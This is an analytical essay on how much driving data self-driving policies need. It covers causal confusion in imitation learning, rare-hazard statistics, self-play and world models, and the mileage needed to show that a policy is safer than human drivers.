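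De Haan and colleagues also reprint another group's results from driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received the car's past path predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, but it drove only 54% as far and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence, which seems overstated because the spread on the 6.49 is ±5.72. The experiments with the added input are more convincing, since only that input changed.

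Recordings alone generally can't show which of several possible causes explain an expert's actions. One remedy is to train policies that use different sets of these causes, then find out which set works by letting the policies act or by asking an expert about situations where they disagree.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) reports a similar failure in the CARLA simulator, where some cars stopped and never set off again. In almost every recorded frame of a car waiting at a red light, the right action is to keep waiting, so the policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. The share of runs that failed this way rose as the training data grew from 2 to 100 hours, and most of the best results came from only 10 hours. A lack of recovery examples is a less likely explanation, because the team had added noise to the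 expert's controls to widen the range of situations in the recordings.

The recordings all came from one simulated town with 2.9 kilometres of road, so the extra 90 hours added many more waits at the same lights but little variety. The NVIDIA and Waymo studies used much more varied data and found no such decline, so the warning applies to repetitive data rather than to data in general. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

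### Whether current policies respond to pedestrians

A direct way to test for causal confusion is to change one thing in a scene and see whether the policy's plan changes. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six publicly released policies this way in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. They took real camera images with a pedestrian near the car's path, erased the pedestrian and compared each policy's plans before and after. They also darkened the original images to look like night.

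In 787 cases, the plan the policy made with the pedestrian removed from the image would have come within a metre of where the pedestrian went. When the pedestrian was visible, the policy avoided them in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). Avoidance meant that the plan shifted by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance. For every policy tested on a second set of images, removing the pedestrian shifted the plans less than half as far as darkening the image did.

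Yang and colleagues treat lighting as irrelevant to the correct plan. That is debatable, since a careful driver slows down at night. But three of the policies planned to drive faster in the dark, one of them by 37%, which is hard to defend whether or not lighting should matter.

The 1.9% probably makes the policies look worse than they are. The car was stationary in most of the original recordings, so the researchers told the policies it was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second, which is an odd input to pair with pictures from a parked car. There were only 53 cases at the recorded speeds, with one avoidance. The test was also open-loop, so a policy that would have braked half a second later gets no credit.

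Even so, the results are worrying because a policy can look safe around pedestrians without responding to them. One of the six, DiffusionDrive, planned to travel only half as far as the human drivers, so it rarely reached a pedestrian. Making it drive at a normal pace could remove that protection. The test doesn't identify which cues the policies used instead of pedestrians.

Policies built on language models may not solve this. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it is unclear whether their better driving scores come from causal reasoning or from shortcuts in language, because the usual metrics don't distinguish between them. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes poor closed-loop driving to causal confusion and reports a 48.64% success rate on a demanding simulated benchmark after its fix, ahead of earlier methods. This improvement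 doesn't prove that causal confusion was the original fault.

### Hazards too rare to repeat

A policy that recovers from its errors and responds to the right cues can still meet a situation its training did not prepare it for. How much this matters depends on how the risk is spread across different situations.

Two hypothetical fleets each have one dangerous event per 10,000 miles. One fleet's policy mishandles 100 hazards that each occur once per million miles, while the other's mishandles 100,000 hazards that each occur once per billion miles. Engineers repair the policy's handling of each hazard the first time it appears, and the repairs never cause new problems. If a hazard occurs $\lambda$ times per mile on average, the chance that it hasn't appeared after $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$, which is also the expected share of the fleet's original risk that remains.

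| Miles driven | Risk left, short list | Risk left, long list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 99% |
| 170.7 million | practically none | 84% |
| 1 billion | practically none | 37% |

After 10 million miles, the engineers with the short list have made about 100 repairs and are almost certainly finished. The engineers with the long list have made about 995 repairs, and a dangerous event still occurs every 10,100 miles. The third row is Waymo's driverless mileage to the end of 2025, included only for scale.

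The safety researcher Phil Koopman has argued against developing self-driving cars by driving them, waiting for failures and fixing each one. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises could make that approach impossible. He suggested using road data to identify whole classes of unusual situations in advance, so that many possible failures could be fixed at once.

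The event rate alone can't show which list a company has, but repetition can. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published an estimate, which he credited to Alan Turing, of the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

$$P(\text{next event is new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of events so far and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Suppose both fleets drive a million miles before any repairs and have about 100 events each. With the short list, around 37 kinds would have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 37%. With the long list, nearly all 100 events would be one-offs, so the estimate is close to 100%. After 10 million miles, the estimate would be nearly zero for the short list and 99% for the long one. A company facing the long list could therefore learn quite early that fixing failures one by one won't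 work.

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the policy and the driving conditions stay the same while events accumulate. It treats a scraped bumper and a death alike unless someone counts them separately. It also depends on how narrowly the analyst defines each kind of event. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights is an edge case for a robotaxi. This event will have many repeats if the analyst 
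classifies it as "pedestrian", but almost none if the category includes the boots.

Rarity also limits what a policy learns from the hazards that do appear. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the long-tail problem arises because dangerous events are both rare and spread across the enormous number of ways a traffic scene can vary. Training reduces average error, which rare disasters barely affect, so it does little to correct them. This is one reason developers give rare events extra weight or create synthetic ones.

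### Whether a policy has to see every hazard

A driver who has never seen a sofa on a motorway still knows to avoid it. One could object, then, that a policy that generalises well shouldn't need a separate example of each hazard either.

Liu and Feng's point about variation helps show how much this objection could matter. Suppose the short list of 100 hazards is correct, but each hazard can vary in ten ways with two options each, such as day or night, wet or dry, and from the left or the right. Each hazard then has 1,024 variants. A policy that treats every variant as a new problem faces the long list, with roughly 100,000 hazards that each occur once per billion miles, but a policy that learns all of a hazard's variants from one example faces only the short list. The same roads can therefore produce either list, depending on the policy.

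Let $k$ be the number of variants that each repair covers. The share of the risk left after $m$ miles is $e^{-km/10^9}$. After 10 million miles, it is 99% with $k = 1$, 90% with $k = 10$, 37% with $k = 100$ and practically zero with $k = 1{,}000$. Each repair therefore has to generalise to hundreds of variants for the fleet to get much safer within that distance. Causal confusion makes this harder, because a policy that responds to a cue that accompanies the cause, rather than to the cause itself, will fail on every variant where the cue is missing.

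The evidence is mixed. In the NVIDIA study, more data reduced the error even on new streets. When Codevilla and colleagues moved their policy to a new town with new weather, its success rate fell only from 97% to 90% on empty roads, but from 83% to 56% in regular traffic. They also noticed that the policy reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were more common in the simulator, though neither should affect its reaction.

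Good performance on ordinary scenes is also a poor predictor of performance on hazardous ones. When Yang and colleagues ranked their six policies on 783 driving scenes, the best one came fifth on the 246 scenes with a pedestrian close to the car's path. None of these results gives a value for $k$.

An experiment could measure how many examples of a hazard a policy needs before it can handle new variants. Researchers would choose a family of hazards, such as loads falling from lorries, and remove every example from the training data. They would then train separate policies with 1, 10 or 100 variants added back, and test each in closed loop on variants it had never seen. If one example worked nearly as well as 100, the objection would be largely right for that family. If failures became less common only on variants very similar to the added ones, it would be wrong. Removing every example would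 be difficult for policies built on language models that have already learned from huge collections of internet text and images. Most of the variants would also have to come from a simulator, so the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

A fleet could provide a second check on whether repairs generalise. If there are 100,000 hazards and each repair fixes only one, the repairs made over 10 million miles of driving should reduce dangerous events by only 1%. A much larger reduction would suggest that each repair covers many variants. The operator would have to keep routes and hours the same throughout, because keeping cars off the streets where failures happen would also reduce failures.

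## Can simulation, self-play or better selection replace real-world miles?

Waiting for a hazard that occurs once per billion miles is expensive, so developers try to learn more from the driving they have already recorded, or simulate situations missing from those recordings. Both approaches can reduce the real miles a policy trains on. One policy trained without any recorded human driving has beaten earlier systems on three simulated benchmarks. But developers still need real-world driving to measure how often each hazard occurs and to find hazards that nobody thought to simulate.

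### Choosing which recordings to use

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so adding more of it at random adds few examples of difficult situations. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a few well-chosen examples would help more. They sorted their recordings into 23 scenario types, using rules about the route, the road layout, nearby traffic and the car's movement. They picked two types their policy handled badly and added examples of each, while keeping the total at 2 million demonstrations.

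When the number of training examples of lane changes near a side road rose from 4,972 to 21,836, the path error for those lane changes fell by 33%. When examples of joining a main road from a side road rose from 643 to 2,569, the error fell by 24.6%, calculated from the paper's error figures (the paper reports 22.8%). Even after the increase, the two types made up only 1.1% and 0.13% of the training data.

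The paper's curve for driving as a whole has an exponent of −0.188, so reducing error by 33% takes about 8.4 times as much data ($0.67^{-1/0.188}$). That is nearly 15 million extra demonstrations, compared with the 17,000 that Zheng and colleagues added for the lane changes. The comparison is rough because the curve averages over all types of driving, and one type may improve faster or slower.

The experiment was open-loop and covered only two types, and the paper doesn't report whether the policy got worse at the others. Dimlioglu and colleagues' more recent selection method also succeeded, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to these two types.

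Selection reduces how much data a policy trains on, but someone still has to record the rare examples. If joining a main road stays as rare as it was in the original 2 million demonstrations, engineers have to search about 8 million demonstrations, or 60,000 hours of driving, to find 2,569 examples. For a hazard that occurs once per billion miles, finding four examples takes about four billion miles of recordings. Engineers also need a search rule that picks out the hazard, and that rule is hard to write if nobody has thought of the hazard.

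Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a policy can handle types of scenario missing from its training data. They removed two: steering around an obstacle at motorway speed, and waiting in a queue to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations, the policy's error was higher on these than on similar types it had trained on. The gap narrowed quickly with up to 2 million demonstrations, and the policy did better on the motorway obstacles than on the familiar scenarios used for comparison. The researchers think the policy combined two skills it had learned separately, driving fast and steering around obstacles at low speed.

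This offers some hope that one example can cover many variants of a hazard. But both missing types combine ordinary skills, and the test measured only distance from a human driver's path.

### Learning without human driving

In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, a policy practises in traffic made up of copies of itself. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy this way at Apple, without any recorded human driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users in each world, and one neural network controls all of them, including the cyclists and pedestrians. Each road user gains points for reaching its assigned destination and staying in its lane, and loses them for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres.

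If all the copies behaved identically, the policy would learn to deal only with drivers like itself. *TerraZero* (2026) therefore gives each road user its own size and its own weights for the scoring rules, and hides the weights from the others, so some drivers are cautious and some run red lights. Up to 5% occasionally can't see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason. The traffic also becomes more competent as the policy improves, which the paper describes as an automatic curriculum.

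A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres (about a billion miles), almost 180 times the distance in Waymo's training set. It takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and costs about $8,000, at under $5 per million kilometres. Much of this driving is also uneventful, so the training software discards about 80% of the samples because the policy would learn almost nothing from them. The policy mastered many of the harder skills, such as merging several lanes into one, only after 90 million to 1.6 billion kilometres, so self-play needs far more driving than imitation does.

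Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three benchmarks without any further training:

| Benchmark | Traffic | Self-play policy | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (Longest6 routes) | Invented scenarios | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan (Val14) | Based on real recordings | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Based on real recordings | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

The researchers' own formula for the Waymax score combines progress with the share of scenarios that had no collision or road departure. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers reviewed them all and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because simulated cars swerved into the policy's car or the scenario began with a collision already under way. These scenarios last only eight seconds, and a simple formula controls the surrounding cars, so real traffic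 could be harder.

In a longer test, the policy averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, according to the paper. The test used a stricter measure, counting any collision or road departure as an incident. But the same policy drove every car, with settings that put safety first. The test also removed the random noise in how the cars moved and returned the traffic lights to normal timing. The result shows that careful copies of the policy can share a road for a very long time with few incidents, but it isn't an estimate of how often the policy would crash among human drivers.

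### What self-play leaves out

Gigaflow's largest omission is perception. It gives the policy the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users, so the policy never has to find a pedestrian in a dark or rainy image. The simulator limits how many road users the policy can observe, but it doesn't explicitly model one vehicle hiding another. The policy did perform well despite some real sensor errors in the nuPlan and Waymax recordings, such as missing traffic-light states. Even so, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about the physical world require first transferring such a policy from simulation to reality.

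Researchers are trying to add images to self-play. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains policies on simple rendered pictures and argues that these don't have to be photorealistic, as long as they preserve the information needed for planning. According to *SHRED* (2026), TerraTransfer connects a self-play policy to a pretrained vision network. A policy can learn when to yield from simple pictures, but recognising real pedestrians through a car's cameras still requires training on real images.

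Self-play also lacks the conventions human drivers follow. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built a similar system on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to deploy it. On one set of CARLA routes, their two policies scored 29 and 30, while Gigaflow's scored 93. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on 57 and 630 simulated years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow, so the gap doesn't show that Gigaflow's result was wrong.

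Some of the failures came from the scoring rule. In the Tartu simulator, a car loses points if it crosses a line at a red light, but the line covers only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car went around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the rest occurred because the simulator and the benchmark define running a red light differently. The researchers had set no penalty for running a stop sign, and their policies mostly stopped only if another vehicle was coming. Of the stop-sign violations they watched, 14% created a dangerous situation.

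Human recordings already contain examples of drivers stopping at these lines, while in self-play an engineer has to write a rule for each convention and check it for loopholes. Engineers also have to check the simulated physics. Early versions of the Tartu policies took sharp curves at impossible speeds until the researchers limited the tyres' grip. The policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, another simulator, until the researchers trained them on cars that varied in how strongly they responded to steering and acceleration. Since a policy can fail when it moves between simulators, developers should expect trouble when it moves to a real car.

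*SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies can diverge from human behaviour and become unable to coordinate with people safely. One remedy is to use some human data. *SPACeR* uses a model of human driving to reward the policy for moving as people do, so developers still need recordings to build that model. The Gigaflow policy shows some of this divergence. It scored 0.62 in a test of how realistically it reproduced recorded traffic, fairly close to the 0.66 scored by the best models trained on human data, but it matched human speeds less closely than any of those models did.

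It isn't clear how much of Gigaflow's success comes from self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that trained alone in simulated traffic with versions that trained alongside up to ten copies of themselves. Training with copies gave no consistent advantage, even with twice as many training updates. Ten copies are far fewer than Gigaflow's 150, but large amounts of simulated practice may matter more than whether copies of the policy drive the other cars.

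Self-play may be especially useful for expanding to new places. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city by training it in a simulator built from the city's map. The developer needs the map but no recordings of people driving there.

### Predicting images as well as a path

Developers can get more training from each recorded mile by using a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in its surroundings. In ordinary imitation learning, a network receives a whole image but only has to output a short path. A path of six points contains 12 numbers, while a small colour image of 256 by 144 pixels contains 110,592. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the image doesn't hold thousands of times as much useful information as the path, but it still holds much more.

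Suppose a pedestrian is standing on the pavement while a human drives straight past. The recorded path would be the same without the pedestrian, so a network that learns only from paths has no reason to represent them. A network that must also predict the next image does, because the pedestrian will appear in it. Li and colleagues call the lack of such information a "supervision deficit". Their DriveVLA-W0 trains on a combined error:

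$$L = L_{\text{path}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{image}}$$

Here $L_{\text{path}}$ is the error in the driven path, $L_{\text{image}}$ is the error in the predicted image, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the image error. When the car drives, the network skips the image prediction to save time.

The researchers tested this on two large vision-language models. One divides images into discrete tokens, much like words, and the other works with continuous features. The table gives the average path error in metres over three seconds:

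| Model and training | 70,000 frames | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token model, path only | 2.85 | 1.54 | 1.48 |
| Token model, path and images | 2.75 | 1.60 | 1.06 |
| Feature model, path only | 3.15 | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| Feature model, path and images | 2.53 | 1.34 | 1.06 |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that image prediction makes additional data more valuable holds for the token model but not for the feature model. Going from 700,000 to 70 million frames reduced the token model's error by 4% when it trained on paths alone and by 34% when it also predicted images. Image prediction lowered the feature model's error, but the extra frames reduced that error by about the same proportion with image prediction (21%) as without it (22%).

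These results also give a rough estimate of how much data image prediction can replace. If error falls as a power law between 700,000 and 70 million frames, the token model with image prediction needs about 1.6 million frames to match the path-only version trained on 70 million. The feature model needs about 33 million, or roughly half. Each estimate is based on two measurements, and they differ too much to suggest that image prediction reduces the data needed by a fixed amount.

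With 70 million frames, image prediction also reduced collisions by 20% for the token model and 16% for the feature model, but with 700,000 frames, the feature model's collisions rose by 11%. The test set had only 100 scenarios, so a few of them could account for much of these changes.

Image prediction still needs real driving, but the recordings can be simpler. In another experiment, training the token model on images alone before teaching it to drive raised its score on the NAVSIM benchmark from 80.7 to 84.1, and including the car's actions in that training raised it to 85.6. Most of the gain came from video, which is much easier to collect than synchronised records of how a car was driven. But the method doesn't guarantee that a policy will respond to the right cue, because the network may represent the pedestrian well and still plan a path that ignores them.

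### Generating scenes that the fleet never met

World models can also produce new training scenes. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a system that generates matching camera and lidar data. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model already trained on a very large collection of videos. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, rearrange the other road users, or convert dashcam footage into the sensor data a Waymo car would have recorded. The example scenes include a tornado, an elephant, and a vehicle ahead with furniture balanced on top.

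Generated scenes could be a good way to deal with the many variants of a known hazard. If a fleet records one load falling from a lorry, engineers can generate the same event at night, in snow or from another lane without waiting for it to happen again. But Waymo doesn't report how much such scenes improve its policy. Generated scenes also can't show how often loads fall from lorries, and they can teach the policy something false if the load bounces or reflects lidar unrealistically. The obvious way to check for such errors is to compare the scenes with real recordings of similar events.

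### Musk's 10 billion miles

In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" was needed for safe unsupervised driving. According to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026), he was responding to a debate about whether NVIDIA could catch up with Tesla. He offered no calculation, and the only reason he gave was that reality has a "super long tail of complexity", as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*.

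Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) had covered about 7.3 billion miles by the end of 2025, going by the yearly totals in Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 10 Billion Miles* (2026), a vendor's blog post. By May it had reached 10.1 billion and was adding about 28.8 million a day, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026). At that pace it would have passed 15 billion in late October.

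Musk may not have meant these miles. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Approaching 9 Billion Miles* (2026), from the same blog, repeats an X user's claim that Musk meant miles driven manually. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) treats the supervised total as the relevant one. A mile driven with the system on becomes training data only if Tesla keeps the recording and trains on it.

With the previous section's hypothetical long list of 100,000 hazards, 10 billion miles could be enough if engineers repaired each hazard the first time it appeared. About 0.45 dangerous events would then remain per 100 million miles. Even if every event killed someone, that would be below the roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads.

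If the list is ten times longer and each hazard is ten times rarer, the fleet starts with the same overall risk, but after 10 billion miles it still has about 3,700 dangerous events per 100 million miles. Musk's number could therefore be about right or far too low, depending on how rare the hazards are and how many variants each repair covers. Neither he nor Tesla appears to have published an estimate of either.

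Events since January don't support treating 10 billion miles as a threshold. After Tesla's supervised fleet passed that total, customers still had to watch the road and be ready to take over, as the transport journalist Hawkins (2026) noted. Basenor reports that Tesla was already running unsupervised robotaxis in Dallas and Houston in April. If that is right, Tesla removed the driver in some places before its supervised fleet reached 10 billion miles.

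### Why the companies' totals are hard to compare

Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, about 2% of Musk's 10 billion, so a company can run a driverless service with far fewer miles on the road. Those miles don't measure how much training data Waymo needed, because the company drove them after deciding its cars were ready. The total also leaves out its supervised driving and the billions of miles it reports in simulation.

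The two companies' policies have different tasks as well. Waymo's cars use lidar, which measures distance directly, while Tesla's system relies mainly on cameras and has to infer distance from images. A detailed map can provide the locations of lanes and traffic lights before a car arrives, so the policy needs fewer examples of confusing junctions. Remote staff can help a stopped car when its policy can't resolve a situation, so the policy doesn't always need to have learned what to do. This only works if the car stops in time, so remote staff can't correct a mistake made at full speed.

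The operating area may matter even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one fleet drives 200 million miles on 10,000 miles of city streets, and another drives 10 billion miles on 4 million miles of road. The city fleet has a fiftieth of the mileage but passes each stretch of road 20,000 times on average, compared with 2,500 for the larger fleet, so it has more chances to learn about an awkward junction on its streets. The larger fleet has the advantage with hazards that can turn up anywhere, such as a sofa that has fallen off a lorry.

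## How many miles would show that a policy is safe?

Kalra and Paddock calculated that comparing a policy's death rate with that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of driverless miles if nobody dies, and billions if the policy is only slightly safer than people. Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of miles needed by including evidence from before the road test, or miles driven by earlier versions of the software.

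### Miles without a death

If a policy has $\lambda$ deaths per mile on average, the chance that it drives $n$ miles without one is

$$P(\text{no deaths}) = (1-\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\lambda n}$$

A long record without deaths would be unlikely if $\lambda$ were high. To reach a confidence level $C$, a statistician rules out every rate that would give such a record a chance below $1-C$. The highest rate left is

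$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{n}$$

If a policy drives $n$ miles without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than about $3/n$ per mile, because $-\ln(0.05)$ is about 3. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that a policy's rate is no higher than that takes 275 million miles without a death at 95% confidence, 422 million at 99%, and 64 million at 50%, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components.

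A 95% confidence level means that a policy exactly as dangerous as human drivers would drive 275 million miles without a death only 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the policy is at least as safe as they are.

Policies safer than human drivers often fail this test too. A policy with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and even one with a tenth of the human rate has only a 74% chance. Testing can continue after a death, but supporting the same limit then takes 435 million miles in total with one death, or 578 million with two.

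Kalra and Paddock's imagined fleet of 100 cars would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Today's much larger fleets can do it sooner, but a company would still have to put the cars on the road before it had this evidence that they are safe.

### Measuring the rate and showing an improvement

A record without deaths gives only an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate itself, the fleet has to have some deaths. If they occur independently, a count of $x$ deaths typically varies by about $\sqrt{x}$ between equally long tests, and a 95% interval extends $1.96\sqrt{x}$ on either side. As a fraction of the count, the margin of error is $\delta = 1.96/\sqrt{x}$, so the number of deaths needed is

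$$x = \left(\frac{1.96}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% requires data on 96 deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many. A margin of 10% requires four times as many deaths and about 35 billion miles.

If the aim is to show that a policy is safer than human drivers, the miles needed depend on how much safer it is. With a human rate $\lambda_0$ and a policy rate $\lambda_1$, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

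$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%. The 0.842 gives a policy whose true rate is $\lambda_1$ an 80% chance of passing the test. A policy 20% safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles. Without the 0.842, it would need 5 billion but have only a 50% chance of passing.

Kalra and Paddock's results, with the time their 100-car fleet would need, are:

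| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no events | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

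Small improvements take the most miles to show. Showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. For a policy that halves the death rate, the formula gives 1.1 billion miles, but it assumes at least 30 deaths, and a fleet driving that far would have about six. An exact calculation gives about 1.8 billion. A policy that prevents four deaths in five needs about 580 million. It takes fewer miles to show that a policy is safer than human drivers when the policy is much safer, but more miles to measure its death rate precisely, because deaths are rarer.

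### When injuries and crashes are a poor guide to deaths

Estimating any rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. Human drivers have about 71 reported injuries for every death, so a fleet with similar rates needs about 1/71 as many miles to measure its injury rate as its death rate. Using injuries or crashes to estimate the reduction in deaths therefore takes fewer miles, but it assumes that deaths fall by the same proportion.

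That works if the policy reduces mild and severe crashes equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 190 human crashes per 100 million miles include 180 low-speed crashes, with one death per 1,000, and 10 high-speed crashes, with 91 deaths per 1,000. Together they cause 1.09 deaths. A policy that prevents 80% of the low-speed crashes but doubles the high-speed ones would have 71% fewer crashes (56) but 70% more deaths (1.86).

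The total crash rate is most misleading when the policy makes mistakes that human drivers rarely make, or when the fleet has driven mostly on slow streets and is about to move to motorways. Analysts can reduce the problem by counting crashes separately for each speed range and crash type. In the example, they would see the rise in high-speed crashes long before they could measure the rise in deaths. But severe crashes, which are the best predictor of deaths, are rarer and so take more miles to count.

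Minor crashes are also harder to compare with the human record, because people often don't report them. Kalra and Paddock say the true rate may be 382 crashes per 100 million miles, twice the reported 190. A fleet that reported every crash and had 300 over that distance would look much worse than human drivers if compared with the reported rate, but better if compared with the higher one.

### What the calculations assume

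All these calculations assume that deaths occur independently and at a constant average rate. The rate can vary from mile to mile. For example, the calculations still hold if a policy is more dangerous at night than by day, as long as the future mix of night and day driving resembles the past mix.

A fleet's overall record may be of little use if the mix of driving conditions changes, as it would in a city with long winters. Suppose a fleet drove 275 million miles without a death, and 1% of those miles were on snow. Those 2.75 million miles support an upper limit no lower than 109 deaths per 100 million miles on snow, which is 100 times the average human rate.

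Large fleets make this problem worse because they accumulate miles faster than they encounter different conditions. About 2,500 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 275 million miles in six months, possibly without driving in winter. An operator could run a longer test with fewer cars, or set separate mileage targets for different conditions. To show the same limit separately for motorways and city streets, the fleet would need to drive 275 million miles on each without a death.

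Deaths may not be independent either, because every car in a fleet can run the same policy. If a faulty map update reaches all the cars at once, several could crash before the operator stops them. The calculation then applies to incidents rather than deaths. Driving 275 million miles without an incident supports an upper limit of 1.09 incidents per 100 million miles, but if each incident would kill five people, the limit on deaths is about 5.5 per 100 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would then take 96 incidents, or 480 deaths.

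The human benchmark also changes over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. If the rate fell by half from there, a fleet would need to drive twice as many miles without a death to show that it matched human drivers.

### Counting evidence from before the road test

An assessor usually knows more about a policy than its road record. For example, engineers may have checked a simple emergency-braking system that works separately from the learned policy. With Bayesian statistics, the assessor can include such knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible death rate, and then update the prior as the fleet drives.

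Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how little a test can establish without a strong prior. They were writing about software for uses such as aircraft and nuclear plants, but the argument works equally well with miles. If an assessor starts with no opinion and the system drives $n$ miles without failing, the chance that it drives another $m$ miles without failing is

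$$P = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

After 275 million miles without a death, a policy has an even chance of driving another 275 million without one. Its chance of driving the next 10 billion without one is under 3%.

With so few failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors could justify an exact probability for every possible death rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a probability $\theta$ that the death rate is at or below some target $\varepsilon$, and a lower bound on any car's death rate. Many priors fit those statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim under test.

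Suppose the claim is that the death rate is no higher than $p$. If nobody has died, the worst prior puts probability $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$ and the rest on a rate barely above $p$, where a dangerous policy is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After $n$ miles without a death, the assessor's confidence in the claim is

$$C = \frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

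and the number of miles needed to reach confidence $C$ is

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

In Zhao and colleagues' example, $p$ is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and $\varepsilon$ is a hundredth of it. The paper gives the results for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the other rows follow from the formula:

| Prior confidence that the policy is 100 times safer than human drivers | Deathless miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
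|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the safety claim is true needs only a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. The comparison is rough because the assessor's Bayesian 95% is the probability that the claim is true, while Kalra and Paddock's 95% means that a policy no safer than human drivers would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

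### Whether the prior does all the work

An obvious objection is that the conclusion comes from the assumption rather than from the driving. In the last row of the table, the assessor accepts the policy without any driving. The 69 million miles raise an assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, and they would raise a sceptic's from 10% to 19%. The two would still disagree almost as much as before, and they would be disagreeing about evidence from before the road test.

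Littlewood and Strigini accept that strong claims need strong priors, but insist that the priors have a scientific basis. The developer's past record is one possible basis. If a method has succeeded in all of $k$ earlier projects and the assessor started with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds again is $(k+1)/(k+2)$. Eight successes out of eight would therefore give a 90% chance of another. But success here means a policy 100 times safer than human drivers, and showing that for one policy takes 27.5 billion miles without a death. No developer has that many miles, or a record of eight such policies.

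Engineers can also divide the system into parts and test each one. Suppose a policy makes a potentially deadly error once per 10,000 miles, and a separate monitor misses one such error in 10,000. If the monitor's misses are independent of how difficult the situation is, a potentially deadly error goes uncaught once per 100 million miles, close to the human death rate. To show that the monitor misses no more than one error in 10,000, engineers would need to see it catch about 30,000 in a row. They could stage those errors on a test track or in simulation in far fewer than 275 million miles.

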